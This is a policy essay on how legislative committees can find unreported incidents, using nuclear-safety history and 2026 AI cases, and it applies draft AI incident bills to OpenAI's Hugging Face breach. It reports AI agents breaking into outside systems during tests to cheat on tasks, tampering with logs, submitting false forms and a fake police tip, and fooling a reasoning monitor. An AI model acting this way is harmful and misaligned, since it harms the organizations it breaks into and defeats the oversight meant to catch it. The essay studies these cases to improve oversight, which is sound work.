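Even a well-protected reporting channel misses events that nobody notices or that people notice but don't report. Legislatures have learned of such events by visiting sites, obtaining documents, asking ministers for figures and reading the news. Most of these discoveries came late, and several depended on luck. A committee can do better by ordering checks designed to find unreported events, and it can estimate how many those checks have missed.

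### American bombs on allied runways

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe where allied air forces kept aircraft ready to carry American nuclear bombs. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the bombs until war began. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, Agnew saw fighters with German markings and fully assembled bombs at a base in Germany, guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if someone tried to take off in one of the planes, but nobody had ever told the soldier what to do.

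A duty to report incidents would not have brought this weakness to the committee, because nobody had taken a bomb, the military had approved the arrangement, and the weapons were officially in American custody. The members found it because they stood next to the aircraft with someone who knew what to ask. The committee reported to President Kennedy in early 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

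On a similar visit to an AI program, members could ask staff to show them, on the running system, which databases an agent can open and who can shut it down. An engineer who came with them could compare the answers with the approval file. These visits are slow and cover only a few sites, which usually know that visitors are coming.

### A contractor's list of reactor incidents

The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The chemical company Du Pont ran its reactors for the government. In August 1988, operators had trouble restarting one of them. That September, a Senate committee and a House subcommittee held a joint hearing and released a 1985 memorandum by a Du Pont employee. It listed about 30 of the most significant reactor incidents in the plant's history, going back to the 1950s. In one, in 1970, a rod melted and contaminated part of a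 reactor building.

It is harder to establish who in the government had known about the incidents. Du Pont maintained that it had told the government's office at the site, while Energy Department officials in Washington said that headquarters had not known. These accounts could both be true if the local office did not pass the reports on. The officials of the 1950s and 1960s had also worked for a different agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the managers of 1988 could not be certain what their predecessors had read. Either way, the company had a list of the incidents that the Department's leaders did not have.

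In 1990 the Department issued a new order on occurrence reporting, the forerunner of Order 232.2A, and reports began to go into a central database that headquarters could search. The memorandum was probably one of several reasons for these changes. Congress had already decided to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in a law that the President signed the same week as the hearing. The new order addressed reporting from the site to headquarters, but not from headquarters to Congress.

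The committees obtained the list because someone at Du Pont had written it for the company's own use. AI contractors probably write similar summaries when they train new staff or decide what to fix first. A committee that asks only for "incident reports" may not get these summaries, so it should also ask for any document that lists or compares past failures, whatever its title.

### Counts from written questions

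Members of the British Parliament have used written questions to get figures on nuclear safety at Faslane and Coulport, two naval sites in Scotland. Faslane is the home port of the nuclear submarines, and Coulport stores the warheads for their missiles. The Ministry of Defence sorts "nuclear site events" into four categories, A to D, with A the most serious. Category A covers an actual or highly likely release of radioactivity to the environment, and Category D covers events that matter mainly as part of a trend. In a 2025 answer, the ministry disclosed a Category A event at Faslane between January 1 and April 22 but did not explain what had happened.

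A member of any party can ask a written question with little effort, and the answer is public. If members ask the same question every year, the answers show when the numbers change. But a minister can refuse details on security grounds, and the figures include only events that staff reported and categorized. An MP who asks how many Category A events occurred won't learn about one that an officer placed in Category C.

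Members of Congress have no equivalent procedure. A committee can subpoena documents, but a member acting alone generally can only ask for them, and companies can give partial answers. In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter demanding information from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, about three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. In a second letter that September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He set a new deadline but could not enforce it on his own.

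### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into a private statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed statistics that were not public. OpenAI said the model did not access personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The company learned of the incident in August, while reviewing its training after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. On September 10, 84 days after the incident, it emailed a publicly listed government address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident later in September, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on October 6.

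Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical contacts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The government lost between 10 and 40 days as a result, depending on when in August the company found out, though neither reason suggests that OpenAI was hiding the breach.

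OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for most of the 84 days. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email. A law that required Australian agencies to report breaches of their own systems would not have produced a report, because the agency that runs Medicare's systems knew of no breach. OpenAI has since begun to monitor training runs as they happen. KBC reports that this let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

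### Visa applications and a murder tip

A Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The Department did not process them because they were all incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic found a group of such cases in late September 2026 and told the government in October.

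Reports differ on when the model sent most of the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while other reports put the 19 in August 2026. If the earlier date is right, the 19 applications were in the Department's records for more than a year before anyone learned that an AI model had written them, since staff had no reason to examine an incomplete form closely.

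Another Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. A spam filter stopped it before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The filter prevented any harm, but it also meant that no detective could notice the tip was odd and ask where it came from.

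According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa case led to the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit that oversees AI. The unit told AI companies to report such behavior and fix it immediately. PJ Media quotes the unit's statement that the process "is not optional" but notes that it didn't specify a penalty. The published accounts describe notice to the affected parties and the authorities, but none mentions Congress. For now, members of Congress would learn of the next case when the executive branch chose to tell them or a reporter found out.

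### The captain of the USS *South Dakota*

On October 14, 2026, the US Navy removed the commanding officer, the second in command and the senior enlisted sailor of the attack submarine USS *South Dakota*, but did not tell the House Armed Services Committee. Two of the committee's members, Joe Courtney and Adam Smith, complained in a letter on November 12, the day after a reporter asked the Navy about the removals. The letter, as described in The Vanguard USA's *USS South Dakota Command Triad Relieved; Congress Not Told* (2026), attributes the removals to an alleged grounding. The Navy had not confirmed a grounding and cited only a loss of confidence in the captain.

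Courtney and Smith acknowledged that no law required the Navy to tell them. They relied on the Navy's long custom of informing the committee about accidents at sea and the removal of a ship's leaders. The submarine was one exception to that custom, and the Navy had also removed a destroyer's commander in September without announcing it, according to Toropin's *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback*. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, promised better communications at his Senate confirmation hearing the week after the letter, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That may restore the custom, but a later secretary could drop it without breaking any law.

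An earlier clue was a medal the Navy gave on October 6 to a member of the submarine's navigation crew for recognizing that shallow water was an immediate danger to the ship. The citation did not explicitly mention a grounding, and the account of the citation comes from a statement the sailor's family posted. Still, one event can produce a medal, a dismissal and perhaps a repair order. These records are harder to keep quiet than an incident report because most of the offices that create them are not thinking about what Congress should know.

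### Searching the logs

The AI cases of 2026 came to light mainly because companies searched their own logs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, according to Casar, although Anthropic's own earliest known incident was already months old. To avoid having to wait for a scandal, a committee can order a search of every program's logs once a year, and an extra one whenever any program reports a serious event that could have happened elsewhere.

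Anthropic's search also shows how an audit can miss events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three break-ins. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which was earlier than the other three.

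The company then searched much more widely:

1. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.
2. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total.
3. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known break-ins again, but no others as serious.

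Anthropic later lowered its severity threshold, which is how it found most of the unwanted forms and similar behavior that it disclosed in October. The statement "We found no others" therefore applied only to cases above a certain severity, and a committee should ask what severity threshold an audit used.

Auditors also shouldn't decide what to search by asking the program which systems had internet access, because the program may be wrong, as Anthropic was. They can check this independently in network records, as long as the program keeps them. A statute should set a minimum period for keeping logs, perhaps two years, since the records of the January break-in would have been lost under a six-month rule.

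A model's explanation of its behavior is weak evidence. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the worst of the break-ins because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. An audit should start with what the system did, such as which machines it contacted and which passwords it used, and then review its written reasoning.

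Cost is the main objection to searching this widely. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. Most government programs will have far fewer logs, and a cheap first scan like Anthropic's can sharply reduce the volume left to review. An auditor can test the scan by planting invented events in a copy of the logs. If the scan finds 15 of 20 planted events, it probably misses about a quarter of the real events that resemble them, and it may miss a larger share of events unlike the planted ones.

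### Sampling by an inspector general

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine a random sample when a full search is too expensive. The results are easy to misread when events are rare. Suppose an AI program ran 10,000 agent sessions last year, and the inspector general's staff find no reportable events in a random sample of 300. If 1 percent of all sessions contained an event, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. The staff can therefore be fairly confident only that fewer than about 100 sessions contained an event.

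The sample is more useful if it includes more of the risky sessions, such as those in which an agent had new permissions, ran overnight or lost contact with its monitoring. The staff must then weight each group by its share of all sessions when they estimate the total.

The inspector general should also sample decisions that an event was not reportable. Those decisions are few, and each involves an event that somebody thought worth raising. This only works if the statute requires programs to record each decision, the reason for it, and the name of the official who made it. Under that rule, the program manager at the supply depot would have had to explain in writing why an agent reading several hundred personnel files was not reportable.

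### Comparing the contractor's records

As Savannah River suggests, auditors can also compare the agency's list of incidents with the contractor's own records. These may include repair tickets, messages to the company that supplied the model, overtime claims for an emergency weekend, or notices to the contractor's insurer. If the contractor's engineers spent three days in April rebuilding a database that an AI agent had damaged, there should be an incident report from April. The contract has to give auditors access to these records, including those of subcontractors.

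Records kept by outsiders whom an AI system affected are less dependable. In Anthropic's first three break-ins, two of the organizations had not detected the activity themselves, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Australian government apparently hadn't noticed the Medicare breach either. An auditor who finds nothing in an outsider's records has therefore learned very little, but an outsider's complaint that matches no incident report is a strong sign that a report is missing.

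### Signed statements that nothing occurred

A committee can require each program to have a named person sign a statement every quarter that it has no unreported incidents. Without such a statement, silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that someone decided not to tell the committee. Signing makes that person responsible for the answer, and someone willing to stay silent may be less willing to sign a false statement.

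No one can honestly promise that "no incidents occurred." In his letter of September 2, Casar asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three break-ins were the only ones. About a week later, the company disclosed the fourth. If an executive had signed such a statement in early August, it would have been false even though the executive believed it. "We know of no incidents" is safer to sign, but an office could sign it every quarter without ever looking for incidents.

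A better statement describes the search as well as the result. It could look like this:

> From July 1 to September 30, we searched the network logs of all 14 systems for connections outside the approved list. Logs for one system are missing from August 3 to August 9. We found no unreported incidents. Each engineer responsible for a system has confirmed this in writing.

A committee can check every sentence of that statement, and its staff can start with the gap in August. Both the program manager and the contractor should sign, because one may know of an event that the other doesn't. The law should also let them correct an honest mistake without penalty if they do so promptly. Otherwise, a signer who later discovers that a statement was wrong will have a reason to hide it.

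### Estimating how many events are missing

An audit finds some of the events that nobody reported. Auditors can also estimate how many remain by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose an AI program reported 40 events last year. Auditors who haven't seen the reports search the logs and find 30 events, and 12 of those turn out to be among the 40. The program had therefore reported 12 of the auditors' 30 events, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all events, its 40 reports are 40 percent of the total, so there were about 100 events:

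total ≈ (reported × found by audit) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

| | Found by audit | Not found by audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not reported | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The reports and the audit together identified 58 different events. The other 42 are an estimate, and their details are unknown. Because only 12 events appear in both lists, chance could have changed the estimate considerably. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent range of roughly 65 to 130 events, so the program may have reported about 30 to 60 percent of them. This range is still narrow enough to reject a claim that the program reports nearly all events.

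### When the two lists are not independent

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which is rarely quite true. Independence means that the audit is as likely to find an event that staff reported as one they didn't.

The estimate is usually too low. Staff and auditors are both more likely to notice an agent that crashes a server than one that quietly reads a file. The obvious events therefore appear in both lists, and this large overlap makes the program seem to report a higher share of events than it does. In the extreme case, some events leave no trace in the logs and nobody reports them. If there were 60 of those on top of the 100, the calculation would still give 100.

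Splitting the events into groups corrects part of this error. Suppose the auditors divide the same 40 reports and 30 findings into events that interrupted someone's work and events that didn't:

| | Reported | Found by audit | Both | Estimated total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted work | 30 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| Did not interrupt work | 10 | 15 | 2 | 75 | 13% |
| Both groups | 40 | 30 | 12 | 120 | 33% |

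The total rises from 100 to 120, and the committee learns that the program reports most of its disruptive events but few of its quiet ones. The figure of 75 is very rough because it depends on just two shared events.

The program can also make the estimate too low by reporting late. Suppose staff hear an audit is coming and quickly report 10 of the 18 events that the auditors would otherwise have found unreported. The program has now reported 50 events, including 22 of the 30 that the auditors find. The estimated total falls to 68, and the program appears to have reported 73 percent of its events. The committee should therefore count only reports filed before it announces the audit. Auditors also make the estimate too low if they use the reports to decide where to search, because they will mostly find events that staff have already reported.

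The estimate comes out too high when reporting an event makes the audit less likely to find it. For example, the program might move the logs of reported events to its lawyers' files, where the auditors don't look. If that hid 6 of the 12 shared events, the audit would find 24 events, 6 of them also reported, and the estimate would be 160. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If a report describes "unauthorized database access" and the auditors describe "use of a stored password", one event will count as two unless someone recognizes that they are the same.

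The estimate can be too high or too low, so a committee shouldn't treat it as a count of hidden incidents or punish a program for missing a target. For AI programs, it seems more likely to be too low, because quiet events are hard for everyone to see. If a careful estimate shows that a program reports 40 percent of its events, the true share is probably no higher.

### No reports, or far too many

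A program that reports no events may be safe, may use AI too little to have had any, or may be failing to report them. Which is most likely depends on how much it uses AI. Suppose similar programs report one event for every 1,000 hours that an agent runs, and events are independent. A program with 1,000 agent hours a year would report no events in more than a third of years by chance alone. A program with 6,000 hours a year would report about six on average, and would report none only about once in 400 years. If both programs report none, the committee should send auditors to the second one first. An official count of zero can also be wrong. For example, the list of Bent Spears (nuclear weapons incidents) omitted the flight from Minot.

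The comparison works only if the other programs report honestly. If all of them hide most of their events, a program that reports nothing will look normal. A committee can use audit estimates to set the expected rate, instead of relying on reports alone.

A large number of trivial reports is also a warning sign, because the committee learns little from them. Suppose a program sends 4,000 reports in a year, almost all of blocked web requests, and none is in the top two severity categories. Staff may be reporting everything because they fear punishment for leaving something out, or the definition may be too broad. Someone may also be hiding a serious event among the trivial ones.

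Auditors can check whether reports were filed in too low a category by reading a random 100 of the 4,000. If 5 belong in a higher category, there are probably around 200 in the whole list, with a plausible range of about 65 to 450. The committee should ask what changed before it blames the program. A jump in trivial reports may be good news if it follows the arrival of a new monitoring tool, but the committee should look more closely if it comes in the month before an audit.

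## A worked example of an AI test that reaches outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No government program took part, and none of the four AI incident bills was law. The case is still a good test of a reporting duty because OpenAI has published the dates when its staff noticed each warning sign.

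### What the agents reached and when people knew

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test tasks and went to get them so they could cheat.

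Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator access to a group of the company's computers, collected passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

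| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reach the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the network. Staff trace it to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find an administrator-level takeover of an internal server that the agents use. They take it offline. |
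| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't detect it. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
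| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May or did not see why it mattered.

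OpenAI is the only source for the dates in May and June. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the intrusion but none of the dates when staff noticed something. A legislature that orders an outside review should let the reviewers choose the period.

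### The same events in a government program

The rest of this section is hypothetical. It assumes that a contractor tests the same two models for the Department of Defense, that its agents break into the same company on the same dates, and that its staff make the connection on July 20. It also assumes that all four bills became law in their current forms, took effect before May 2026, and cover this contractor.

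No milestone in S. 4656 would trigger notice, because its 15-day duty applies to operational deployment and nobody deployed anything. A program's own list of capability milestones might trigger it. The list could include the first time a model finds and uses a previously unknown software flaw without help. OpenAI's agents did that on June 26, and its staff knew about the flaw by July 6, when they reported it to the software's developer. If a milestone notice were due within a week, the committees would have it by July 13, the last day of the intrusion. They would learn that the model had a dangerous new skill, but perhaps not that it had used the skill against the program's own server.

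The events clearly meet most of the definitions of an incident. The agents operated outside approved guardrails and caused unintended security harm, which satisfies section 1501 of H.R. 8800. They got around safeguards and gained unauthorized access, which satisfies H.R. 9477. S. 5601 is harder to apply because someone would have to decide whether a break-in at a commercial website presents an "acute national security risk", though the exercise assumes it does.

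The clause of S. 4656 that most obviously applies covers concerning model behavior, which includes unauthorized autonomous action. But the U.S. Senate bill also covers compromises of the software used to train or evaluate a model, and unauthorized changes to evaluation systems. Neither of these clauses requires a human attacker. OpenAI's agents took control of a server that supplied software for training and testing, and altered stored software that later tests could have loaded, although OpenAI found no sign that any did. The contractor has 7 days to report concerning behavior but only 72 hours to report tampering, so a careful contractor would use the shorter deadline.

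The program can choose a severity category using the visible facts suggested earlier for AI events. The agents acted on someone else's computers, so the event belongs at least in the second-highest category. It belongs in the highest if the system is still acting outside its limits and nobody has confirmed a way to stop it. On July 20 the answer to that test would be "unknown". OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours, but it did not report all work with that family of models shut down until July 23, and it then found another version, which it shut down on July 29. Since "unknown" counts as "yes", the committees should get a telephone call on July 20. The program could lower the category once someone outside the program agreed that every copy was off.

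The contractor would report to the Department of Defense under S. 4656 and to the Commerce Department under H.R. 9477. The Secretary of Defense would then notify the Armed Services Committees, and the Commerce Department would inform its ten recipients in Congress.

Neither S. 4656 nor H.R. 9477 requires anyone to notify the company whose systems the agents broke into. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. A drafter should make such notice compulsory, because the victim may need to change its passwords and may know things the program doesn't.

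### The last lawful day for notice

The table counts from discovery on July 20 and assumes that everyone uses all the time the bills allow.

| Bill and clause | Contractor reports by | Congress hears by |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477, imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | July 27 | July 29 |
| S. 5601, acute national security risk | July 23 | July 30 |
| S. 4656, tampering or supply chain compromise | July 23 | July 30 |
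| S. 4656, concerning model behavior | July 27 | August 3 |
| H.R. 8800, section 1501 | "Prompt" | The next annual report, possibly as late as December 31, 2027 |

If the Department's own staff had run the test and discovered the intrusion, the deadline under S. 4656 would be July 27.

The July 29 date is the least certain. A contractor filing on July 27 could argue that the risk was no longer "ongoing" because the break-in had ended two weeks earlier. Congress would then probably hear by August 26, if the U.S. House of Representatives bill is read as its drafters likely intended. The best counterargument is that one version of the model was still running.

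If staff had noticed the intrusion on July 11, the day it began, the deadlines would be nine days earlier, on July 20 under H.R. 9477, July 21 under S. 5601 and July 25 under the model-behavior clause of S. 4656. The due date for the annual report under section 1501 would not change.

The delay comes partly from detection and partly from reporting. Under the model-behavior clause, Congress could lawfully hear as late as 23 days after the intrusion began. Nobody noticed the intrusion for the first nine days, and the bill allows another 14 for reporting. Under H.R. 9477, the total is 18 days, with nine for detection and nine for reporting. Better monitoring and shorter deadlines would therefore help about equally in this case, if July 11 is the right date to count from.

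Using July 11 as the discovery date may be too generous to the program, because staff had already seen agents break limits. Each of those earlier events was arguably reportable. The next table applies the same deadlines, including H.R. 9477's 48-hour rule, to each possible discovery date. A contractor could dispute that the early events were serious enough to trigger the 48-hour rule.

| Discovery | H.R. 9477 | S. 5601 | S. 4656, model behavior |
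|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | June 4 | June 5 | June 9 |
| June 27 | July 6 | July 7 | July 11 |
| July 5 | July 14 | July 15 | July 19 |
| July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | July 25 |
| July 20 | July 29 | July 30 | August 3 |

A notice based on the May sighting would have reached Congress at least a month before the break-in. About 55 days passed between that sighting and July 20, far longer than any of the three bills allows for reporting. People had seen the behavior but had not classified it as serious.

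Under the reasonable-person test in S. 4656, a committee could argue that the contractor's deadline started with one of the earlier sightings. By June 27, responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network in unintended ways. The contractor could reply that these events stayed inside its own systems, and that security tools raise many alerts that turn out to be harmless. That defense is decent for the June events but weak for the May ones, because the agents had already reached the internet by May.

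Treating "unknown" as "yes" would also have helped on July 5. Staff who found the compromised server could not have ruled out that the agents had acted on outside computers, so the event would have gone into the second-highest category. With a seven-day limit, the committees would have received written notice by July 12.

It's hard to know whether an earlier notice would have prevented the break-in. A committee that received one on July 7 might not have read it by July 11. The notice would more likely have helped inside the program, where someone senior would have had to sign it and might have asked whether anything similar had happened before.

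### A first notice and the 30-day update

After the telephone call on July 20, the Department could send this written notice the next day:

> **Initial notice, July 21, 2026. Unclassified.** On July 20 the contractor found evidence that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had entered the systems of a private company that hosts AI models. The company had announced an intrusion on July 16. The test used an unreleased research model and a commercial model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents also took control of part of the contractor's own network. We do not know when the agents first got out, how they did it, what data they took, or whether they entered other organizations' systems. We also do not know whether any copy can still act outside the test, but we are assuming that one can. The contractor has stopped the test, removed administrator accounts that the agents created, told the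 company, and begun preserving records. It has not confirmed that every copy of the models is off. We know of no effect on Department missions. We will send the next update by August 20, or sooner if we learn anything important.

The notice addresses all six items that S. 4656 requires, even where the answer is "unknown". It includes no guesses about motive and doesn't assign blame.

In the real case, OpenAI (2026) posted its first public notice on July 21, added to it on July 29, and linked to its full findings on August 26. A 30-day update would have been due six days before those findings, so parts of it might still have been incomplete. It should mark those parts and add the following:

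- *Dates.* The update should say when agents first left the test environment. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, after the tests resumed, and had done so in other work by May 26.
- *What the agents entered and took.* This should cover each organization separately and say whether its owner knows.
- *Earlier warnings.* The committees need to know who saw them, who decided that they were not serious, and why.
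- *Scale.* In a summary of the outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The update should also list every program that uses the same models.
- *Behavior with normal safeguards.* OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test could fall more than 100-fold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT.
- *The state of the records.* Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its graders and monitors rely on.
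- *Earlier predictions.* The program should attach its written baseline and any risk assessment it made before the test.
- *Repairs.* Each one needs a completion date.
- *Corrections.* The first notice mentions two models, but OpenAI later found that agents running on a third had regained administrator access to its network on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### If the agents had reached nothing

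If a network filter had blocked every attempt to leave the test environment, and staff had found the attempts in the logs on July 20, the event would have been a near-miss. Its severity would have dropped two levels, to the category for broken limits and unpredicted dangerous abilities, and the committees would have received written notice within weeks.

The deadline under S. 4656 is still August 3, because its model-behavior clause doesn't require harm. H.R. 9477 also covers attempts to gain unauthorized access, but without a continuing danger, the deadline moves from July 29 to August 26. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline in this case. S. 5601 probably no longer applies. The event would count toward the annual total under Section 1501 if officials accepted that it could have caused significant harm.

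Cases like this should become more common as monitoring improves. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a law required notice only of completed break-ins, better monitoring would reduce the number of notices even as the models grew more capable, and a committee could wrongly conclude from the decline that the models had become safer.

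### If the target had been classified

If the agents had instead entered a classified military network, the deadlines in the four bills would stay the same, but the existing law on defense security failures might also apply. If the Secretary of Defense determined on July 20 that the agents had compromised classified information, that law would require notice by August 19.

The notice would need two parts. An unclassified page could give the dates, the severity category and whether the agents were under control, and a classified annex would name the network and describe what the agents took. If the network belonged to an intelligence agency, the intelligence committees should also receive both parts.

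Secrecy could also delay the discovery that an AI system caused an intrusion. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords that OpenAI found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A contractor's staff might not have the clearance to compare evidence this way, and the owner of a classified network might assume that a foreign government was responsible. A statute could assign one cleared office to compare AI incidents with unexplained intrusions. Cyber Command would be a sensible choice, since S. 4656 already sends it every contractor's report.

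### If the program says it expected this

Finally, the contractor might accept the facts but deny that the behavior was unexpected, and it would have a reasonable argument. The test measured hacking ability with safeguards off, and OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that affects all leading models. The people who made the test had also warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The contractor could say that agents facing impossible tasks were bound to look for another way to get the answers.

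This argument doesn't matter under section 1501, because breaking a guardrail counts whether or not anyone expected it. H.R. 9477 exempts behavior in a test only if the test was designed to produce that behavior and was its only cause. This test was designed to see whether models could exploit flaws in assigned targets, not whether they would break into another company. In May, an OpenAI agent also tried to get around the internet block outside a hacking test, while it was filling in a spreadsheet.

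The argument could succeed under the model-behavior clause of S. 4656, which excludes behavior the contractor has already disclosed to the Department. If the contractor had mentioned in a June briefing that its agents sometimes reached the internet, it could claim that the August 3 deadline no longer applied. The July 30 deadline for tampering would still apply because the tampering clause has no such exception.

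A written baseline would settle most of the dispute. The committee's staff would look for an entry, dated before the test, predicting that agents would enter outside systems. An entry such as "Agents may seek unintended solutions" is too vague to count. If the program made a specific prediction, the event was not an anomaly, but it was still an incident because the agents broke an approved limit and caused harm. The committee should then ask why the program resumed testing on July 7 with controls that the agents got past by the next day.
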